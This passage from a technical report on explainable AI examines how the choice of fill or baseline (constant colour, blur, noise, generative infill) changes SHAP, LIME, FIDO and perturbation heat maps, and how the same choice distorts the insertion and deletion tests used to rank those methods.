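A background dataset also requires more computation. With 1,000 masks and 100 backgrounds, the classifier has to run 100,000 times. *Machine-learning-enabled interpretation of tribological deformation patterns in large-scale MD data* (2025) applied SHAP to a materials science model that takes images together with other data. The image calculations required so much computation that the study held the other data fixed. In many cases, the regions that SHAP marked as influential did not fit the class the model had predicted.

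*MorphoSHAP* (2026), which builds on Shapley values, compared six fills: grey, blur, noise, white, black and the image's mean colour. The area under the insertion curve was 0.882 with the mean colour, 0.875 with grey and 0.786 with black. Most of the drop with black came from satellite images, where it produced severe out-of-distribution effects. Like DiffID, the area under the curve scores each map separately. Two maps that highlight different pixels can get the same score, so these figures don't measure how far the hot regions moved when the fill changed.

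### LIME: the fill and the segments

LIME requires a choice of regions as well as a fill. It divides the picture into segments before it draws any masks, and *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) describes this as assigning every pixel to exactly one segment. The usual fills are black and the segment's own mean colour. The mean colour worked badly on brain scans.

*Inpainting Insights* (2026) tested these two and six other simple fills: the mean colour of the whole image, the mean colour of the neighbouring segments, and four kinds of median colour taken from the image's border, the neighbours or all the segments. In a photograph of a band-aid, LIME did not rank the band-aid as the most important segment with any of the eight fills. The study found that LIME has difficulty when the fill resembles the segment it replaces and when the segment's shape reveals what was there.

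All the pixels in a segment share one score, so the segments limit what the heat map can show. For example, the classifier for the four-pixel picture (9, 2, 8, 2) from the beginning of the report subtracts the right column from the left. The table gives LIME's scores for that difference when the segments are the two rows and when they are the two columns.

| Fill | Top row, bottom row | Left column, right column |
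|---|---|---|
| Black | 7, 6 | 17, −4 |
| White | 7, 6 | −3, 16 |
| Segment's mean colour | 7, 6 | 0, 0 |

With rows as segments, the scores are the same for all three fills. Someone who varied only the fill might conclude that the heat map was reliable, although it can't show that the classifier compares left with right. With columns, the heat map can show this, but the fill changes the scores completely. The mean colour makes every score zero, because replacing both pixels in a column with their mean leaves the column's sum unchanged.

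Smaller segments can mark regions more precisely, but their scores are harder to estimate. Karakaya and Ercetin measure this difficulty by the number of bits needed to identify the important segments, which is about 19 for five important segments among 40 and about 36 for five among 400. Each run of the classifier supplies a limited amount of information. They prove that if an explanation requires more bits per run than that limit, the probability of identifying the wrong segments approaches 1 as the task grows, whatever method is used to fit the scores. The proof simplifies by treating the classifier's departures from a linear formula as random noise, but it suggests that finer segments require more runs.

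## Blur, realistic infill and the deletion test

Filling a region with the mean colour usually does less damage than filling it with black, but a flat patch of any colour still looks unlike the photographs a classifier learned from. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) argue that an explanation should instead compare the picture with a plausible alternative. In slides for a talk on the method, they imagine someone who suspects cancer because of one part of an image, but who would not have worried if that part had been its usual colour. Filling that part with grey might also remove the suspicion, but the useful comparison is with ordinary tissue.

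### Constant colour, noise and blur

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, had already looked for changes that resemble natural imaging effects. They tried three fills: an average colour, random noise, and a blurred copy of the photograph. Their mask m can take any value between 0 and 1, so a pixel can be partly hidden. With blur, the mask controls how far each pixel mixes with its neighbours.

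A search then looks for the smallest region that matters. In what they call the deletion game, it minimises

λ‖1 − m‖₁ + f_c(x′)

where x′ is the masked picture, f_c is the classifier's confidence in the original class c, and ‖1 − m‖₁ adds up how much of the picture the mask hides. A larger λ makes hiding more expensive. The preservation game minimises λ‖m‖₁ − f_c(x′) instead, which keeps as little as possible while the confidence stays high. The two games resemble the searches for a necessary and a sufficient explanation, with confidence in place of a fixed label.

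The search often exploited weaknesses of the network. In one picture, it produced swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, with a constant fill, it left a pole visible and produced sharp, unnatural shapes in the sky. Fong and Vedaldi found this more common with noise and constant colours than with blur, because the first two create sharp contrasts. They also made the masks smoother, computed them on a coarse grid and shifted the picture slightly at random during the search.

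Anybody can check whether these masks are right by editing the picture. For example, another method had highlighted a truck's back bumper, but when Fong and Vedaldi hid the bumper, the network's confidence in "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850.

### Painting in a plausible alternative

Chang and colleagues replace the blur with content from a generative model, which paints the hidden region to match what remains visible. Ideally, the classifier's confidence in class c without the hidden pixels would be an average over everything that could plausibly have been there:

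p(c | visible) = average of p(c | visible, hidden) over hidden ~ p(hidden | visible)

Nobody knows the true distribution p(hidden | visible), so the generative model supplies an approximation. The method, called FIDO, can search for the smallest region whose replacement lowers the classifier's score or the smallest region that maintains the score when everything else changes. The second search works as follows:

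1. FIDO gives each cell of a 56 by 56 grid a probability of 0.5 of staying visible.
2. It draws a batch of masks at random from these probabilities.
3. For each mask, the generative model paints the hidden parts.
4. FIDO runs the classifier on the results and adjusts the probabilities to reduce −s + λk, where k is the number of visible pixels and s is the log-odds of the class, log p − log(1 − p).
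5. After 300 batches, the probabilities form the heat map.

The first search minimizes s + λk, where k is the number of replaced pixels. In the paper's penalties, a mask value of 1 means "replaced", but in its infill formula 1 means "kept". Each image takes about a minute on a single GPU.

Chang and colleagues mostly used the second search because the first produced more artifacts. They suspect that lowering the score is too easy, since any change that favours one of the 999 other ImageNet classes will do it. Raising the score of one particular class is harder to do by accident.

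Generative infill also makes the context set depend on the candidate set of pixels, because the visible pixels determine which backgrounds are plausible. A fixed fill gives every candidate the same background. The nesting rule requires the same context set K for all candidates, so it doesn't apply to infill.

### How the heat maps differ

FIDO can also run with simple fills, which makes it possible to change the fill and keep the search. Chang and colleagues did this for a ResNet on the 50,000 validation pictures of ImageNet. For each picture they drew the smallest box around all pixels with a score above 0.5. The localisation error is the share of pictures in which this box did not match a human-drawn box around the object. The saliency metric is

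log max(area, 0.05) − log p

where the area is the box's share of the picture, and p is the classifier's confidence after it receives only the contents of the box, enlarged to full size. Lower values are better for both measures.

| Fill | Localisation error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset's mean colour | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Random colours | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Average of nearby visible pixels | 46.7% | 0.543 |
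| Variational autoencoder (VAE) | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| Generative adversarial network (CA-GAN) | 57.0% | −0.021 |

CA-GAN, the strongest generative model tested, has by far the best saliency metric and the worst localisation error. A centred box covering half of every picture has a localisation error of only 46.9%. Chang and colleagues reply that FIDO marks small, informative areas, so its boxes need not match the large boxes that people draw. Some of these areas lie outside the object. In a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, the map includes part of the net around it. The defence is reasonable, because a classifier may well use the net to recognise the fish.

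The saliency metric is stronger evidence than the paper's other test, because cropping a picture doesn't require a fill. The other test replaced pixels in order of their scores in the saliency map and counted how many replacements it took to lower the classifier's score. The maps made with CA-GAN needed the fewest, but CA-GAN also supplied the replacements, and Chang and colleagues concede that this may have favoured those maps. They note that the VAE and the average of nearby pixels also beat the simple fills in this test.

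The CA-GAN fill and FIDO's search each improved the saliency metric, where lower is better. On 1,000 pictures, Fong and Vedaldi's search scored 1.097 with blur and 0.535 with CA-GAN, at the best of eight settings. FIDO scored 0.763 with blur and −0.092 with CA-GAN.

A map may also be small partly because the generative model can fill in hidden parts of the object. If a goose's head and a few feathers remain visible, the model may paint more goose around them, giving the classifier evidence that the visible pixels didn't contain. Chang and colleagues hid further parts of one such map by hand, and the score fell. This doesn't show whether the classifier used those pixels directly or the generative model used them to paint a goose. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can only be as good as its generative model.

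### The insertion and deletion tests

Researchers usually compare heat maps using two tests from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018). The deletion test hides a picture's pixels in order of their scores, highest first, and records the classifier's confidence after each step. If the highest-scoring pixels are the important ones, confidence should fall quickly, so a small area under the confidence curve counts as good. The insertion test adds the pixels in the same order to a picture without content, so a large area counts as good. Chockler and colleagues used the insertion test to compare ReX with other tools.

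Neither test needs a person to mark which parts of the image matter. Petsiuk and colleagues wanted to avoid human marking because a network may recognise a car partly by the road, and comparing a map with a human outline of the car would penalise the map for including the road.

Petsiuk and colleagues chose different fills for the insertion and deletion tests. Their insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph, which has no sharp edges, because pixels inserted on a plain canvas can form a misleading shape, such as an oval patch that could look like a balloon. Their deletion test uses a constant value instead, because a good classifier can often guess the content of a small blurred region from its surroundings. This pairing is still in use. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026), which explains classifiers of extremely large images, also inserts pixels into a blurred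 image.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) points out that the deletion test rewards maps with a few sharp peaks, while the insertion test also rewards maps that spread their scores over secondary details. The paper prefers deletion because it begins with the real photograph and stays close to it during the first steps, whereas insertion begins far from it.

For the four-pixel picture (9, 2, 8, 2), the fill can decide which heat map scores better on the deletion test. The classifier's output is again the sum of the left column minus the sum of the right, which is 13 before any deletion. One heat map, made with a black fill, ranks the pixels top left, bottom left, top right, bottom right. The other, made with a white fill, ranks them top right, bottom right, top left, bottom left. The table gives the output after each deletion.

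| Fill in the deletion test | Map that ranks the left column first | Map that ranks the right column first |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 4, −4, −2, 0 (average −0.5) | 15, 17, 8, 0 (average 10) |
| White | 14, 16, 8, 0 (average 9.5) | 5, −3, −2, 0 (average 0) |

A lower average is better, so each map scores better on the test that uses its own fill. The insertion test ranks the maps the same way, with averages of 13.5 and 3 on a black canvas and 3.5 and 13 on a white one.

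Comparing each map with a random order of pixels also helps. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) did this with 198 images from a dataset of semiconductor wafers. For a small vision transformer, the heat maps had an average deletion score of 0.221, compared with 0.480 for a random order. For a DenseNet, the heat maps scored 0.544 and the random order scored 0.508, so the random order did better.

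A random order can score well on the deletion test because it scatters holes over the whole picture. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) found that removing informative pixels and isolating the remaining ones both lower the classifier's output. The deletion score combines the two effects.

### Eleven fills and more than fifteen methods

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues measured how much the fill affects these tests. They used a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, more than 2,000 pictures and more than 15 methods for making heat maps. Their eleven fills were:

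- four single colours (zero, the dataset's mean colour, its median colour and a random colour);
- two kinds of noise, uniform and normal;
- the average colour of the picture itself;
- the hidden pixels in shuffled order, with pixels moving either across the whole picture or only nearby;
- two fills that treat the picture as a sum of waves and shuffle either the strengths of the waves or their positions.

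The ranking of methods under the deletion test changed greatly with the fill, so anyone could favour a particular method by choosing a suitable fill. The deletion rankings were equally unstable for a vision transformer. The insertion ranking was much more stable than the deletion ranking for the ResNet50, but only slightly more stable for the transformer.

Picard and colleagues do not take the stable insertion ranking for the ResNet50 as a sign of quality. At every step of the deletion and insertion tests, they measured how unusual the picture was for the network by the distance between its internal representation and that of the nearest training image. They then identified the steps that contribute 80% of each score, a cut-off they chose. For deletion, these were mostly early steps, where the picture still resembled a photograph, while for insertion they were mostly steps with out-of-distribution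 images. They conclude that insertion rewards maps that quickly bring the picture back to something the network can recognise, whichever fill it started from. A stable ranking may therefore reflect how the network handles unusual pictures.

Blücher and colleagues proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, and found that this made rankings more consistent. Picard and colleagues tested this combined score with ten fills and twelve methods, and found that the rankings still depended on the fill. They think the earlier study missed this because it included no fills that remove much information.

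### The same effect in a linear classifier

Even a classifier that only multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results has this problem. If pixel i has value xᵢ and weight wᵢ, replacing it with the fill value bᵢ lowers the output by

wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ)

For a linear classifier and a fill of zero, the best order for the deletion test ranks pixels by wᵢxᵢ, largest first. Picard and colleagues prove that integrated gradients with a zero reference, RISE and two other methods all produce this ranking, so all four get the best possible score. Saliency ranks pixels by the gradient alone, which here is wᵢ, and generally does worse.

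A second proof is meant to show that Saliency is the best method when deleting a pixel means adding random noise between 0 and 1 to it. With this noise, the best order does depend only on the weights, but the proof gets that order backwards. The noise adds 0.5 to a pixel on average, which raises the output wherever the weight is positive. Deleting the pixels with the lowest weights first therefore gives the lowest deletion score, and Saliency's order gives the highest. The broader claim still holds, because the best order for adding noise differs from the best order for replacing pixels with zero.

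The formula also explains the result for the four-pixel picture. For a linear classifier, a method that measures the effect of replacing each pixel with b ranks the pixels in the best order for a test that uses the same b. So a good score may show only that the map and the test use the same fill value.

### A husky in the snow

Generative infill may help because it keeps the altered pictures realistic. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review, had already used simple inpainting in a version of the deletion test to avoid visual artefacts. However, Picard and colleagues object that a fill based on the rest of the picture can restore the information that the test is meant to remove.

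They adapt the well-known example of a classifier that is meant to distinguish huskies from wolves but relies only on the snow. Suppose it labels a photograph "husky" because the background is snowy. A correct heat map marks the snow, so the deletion test removes the snow first. The generative model then fills the gap with more snow, based on the husky and the snow that remains. The label doesn't change, so the correct map scores badly. If a map wrongly marks the dog, the test removes the dog and the generative model replaces it with snow, which adds to the evidence for "husky". That map also scores badly, so the test doesn't distinguish the correct map from the wrong one.

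In another of their examples, one map ranks the pixels randomly and a second ranks them in a more structured way. A diffusion model reconstructs almost the same picture after both deletions, so the deletion scores are identical.

The objection applies to FIDO's explanations as well as to tests. If FIDO looks for the smallest region that keeps the label, a small patch of snow may be enough, because the generative model can extend it over the rest of the background. The map would correctly highlight snow but understate how much of it the classifier needs. If FIDO looks for the smallest region whose replacement removes the label, it may have to replace nearly all of the snow before the generative model paints anything else. Neither result is an error, because a patch of snow is redundant when the surrounding snow makes it predictable. But a user who wants to know whether the classifier relies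 on snow needs a comparison with the same husky on grass, and a realistic infill may never produce one.

### Removing information without producing strange pictures

Picard and colleagues want a fill to remove information while keeping the picture similar to those the network was trained on. They measure the first by how far the network's raw class scores fall as the fill covers more of the picture, and the second by the distance to the nearest training image. None of the existing fills did well on both, and those that removed more information also made the picture less like the training images.

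*Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks* (2022) had described the same trade-off. It arises with blur because a slight blur leaves much of the content recognisable, while a very strong one resembles a constant colour. LIME's usual fill, the mean colour of each segment, is also gentle. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) found that it hides less from a classifier than using one colour for all segments, whichever colour that is, and that the difference grows as the segments get smaller.

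A picture made up entirely of the fill also shouldn't make the network score one class above the others. Picard and colleagues tested eight fills on a ResNet50 and report that it confidently assigned classes to most of them, but Chanchal and colleagues observed nearly equal confidence across classes for solid colours. Both observations may be right, since the studies used different networks and different sets of fills, but a user can't assume that a blank picture is neutral.

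Picard and colleagues conclude from this that a fill should depend on the network, because a patch that is empty for one network may carry information for another. They also conclude that the fill should not depend on the picture, since it could then bring back what the test removed, like the snow around the husky.

They construct such a fill with feature visualisation, a technique that adjusts an image until it produces a desired response inside a network:

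1. Describe an image as a sum of waves, each with a strength and a position.
2. Set the strengths r to their average over the dataset and keep them fixed, so that the image has the same balance of coarse and fine structure as real photographs.
3. Run the image through the network as far as the second-to-last layer.
4. Adjust the positions φ to bring the activations in that layer as close to zero as possible.

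The procedure minimises ‖f_ℓ(F⁻¹(r e^{iφ}))‖², where F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image and f_ℓ is the network up to that layer. If the activations reach zero, the class scores depend only on the last layer's biases. The procedure gave very different images across nine networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet.

According to Picard and colleagues, this fill removes more information than the existing ones while staying closer to the training data. The comparison somewhat favours it, because removed information is measured by low class scores, and the search directly minimises the activations that determine those scores. The activations are also close to zero only when the fill covers the whole image, so a piece of it next to half a husky could still form a misleading edge or shape. Even a perfect result might not be completely neutral, because the constants in the last layer may differ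 between classes. Picard and colleagues add that the search may not find the best image.

The new fill also doesn't identify the best heat map. A better trade-off makes a ranking more credible, but there is still no correct ranking to compare it with. Picard and colleagues leave open whether better generative models could provide a trustworthy fill that depends on the picture.

### A starfish and a bison

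Chockler and colleagues have a separate objection to the deletion test, which would apply even with a perfect fill. In the 2026 version of the ReX paper, they compare a photograph of a starfish, whose deletion score of 0.32 looks poor, with one of a bison, whose score of 0.1 looks good. But the starfish also has an insertion score of 0.97, which suggests that its map is accurate. Its deletion score is poor because the picture contains four separate sufficient sets of pixels, each marked by its own peak in the heat map, and the network continues to recognise the starfish until the test has damaged all four. The bison picture has only one such set.

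In a made-up example, an image has 100 regions and four sufficient sets of five regions each, with no overlap. The classifier returns the label as long as at least one set is intact. If a map ranks the regions one set after another, the label survives the first 15 deletions. If it ranks one region from each set first, the label survives only three. If there were only one sufficient set and the map ranked it first, the first deletion would remove the label.

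Having more sufficient sets in an image raises the lowest deletion score that any map can achieve, so a map that scores 0.32 on one photograph isn't necessarily worse than one that scores 0.1 on another. Within a single image, the score also depends on the order in which the map ranks pixels. The deletion test rewards maps that first rank a small set of pixels overlapping every sufficient set, as a necessary explanation does. ReX ranks pixels to find sufficient sets, so it may do well at insertion and less well at deletion.

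The averages for ResNet50 on ImageNet fit this account. GradientSHAP, in the table below, estimates Shapley values from gradients.

| Tool | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ReX | 1.11 | 0.34 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.01 | 0.41 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.25 | 0.26 |

Insertion scores can exceed 1 because Chockler and colleagues divide by the confidence for the complete image, and the confidence for a partly masked image is sometimes higher. All five tools explained the same images, so the number of sufficient sets can't by itself account for the gap between ReX and GradientSHAP. Chockler and colleagues argue that a low deletion score requires deleting pixels almost at random after the first sufficient set, which breaks up the other sets. Scattered holes probably do lower the score, as they did on the wafer images.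 But KernelSHAP's two scores are almost equal, as expected from a random order, and GradientSHAP's deletion score is far lower. GradientSHAP's ranking must therefore contain some information about which pixels are damaging to remove, even though it is a poor guide to which pixels are sufficient.

### Retraining and later tests

An older response to strange pictures was to train the network on them. In ROAR (Remove and Retrain), Hooker and colleagues (2019) replaced the highest-ranked pixels throughout the training and test pictures, trained a new network and measured its accuracy. The reason, as Picard and colleagues summarise it, is that when performance falls on out-of-distribution pictures, it is difficult to tell whether the missing information or the unfamiliar input caused the fall. Retraining makes the altered pictures familiar, but the new network may also learn to use different evidence.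 If ROAR removed all the snow from the husky pictures, a new network could learn to recognise the dog, and its high accuracy would count against a map that correctly showed the old network relied on snow.

ROAD (Remove and Debias), which Rong and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoids retraining. It fills each removed pixel with a slightly noisy average of its neighbours, which makes the shape of the removed region harder to recognise. The result again depends on the fill, which takes its content from the surrounding picture.

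More recent work still uses the insertion and deletion tests. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) train a second network, Ra-NEM, to rank pixels so that the ranking does well on both. They also check how the fill affects the results for a ConvNeXt network. The table gives the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better.

| Method | Noise | Zero | Blur |
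|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.429 | 0.466 | 0.261 |
| RISE | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.198 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.160 |

The fill changes the scores but not the order of the methods, and Møller and colleagues regard the ranking as stable. This doesn't contradict *Back to the Baseline*, which compared many more methods and fills. Three methods with such different scores are unlikely to change order. Even here, Ra-NEM's lead over RISE falls from 0.199 with the zero fill to 0.063 with blur. Ra-NEM was also trained on all three fills, an advantage the other two methods lack. A fill not used in its training, such as shuffled pixels or the fill that Picard and colleagues propose, would be a harder test.
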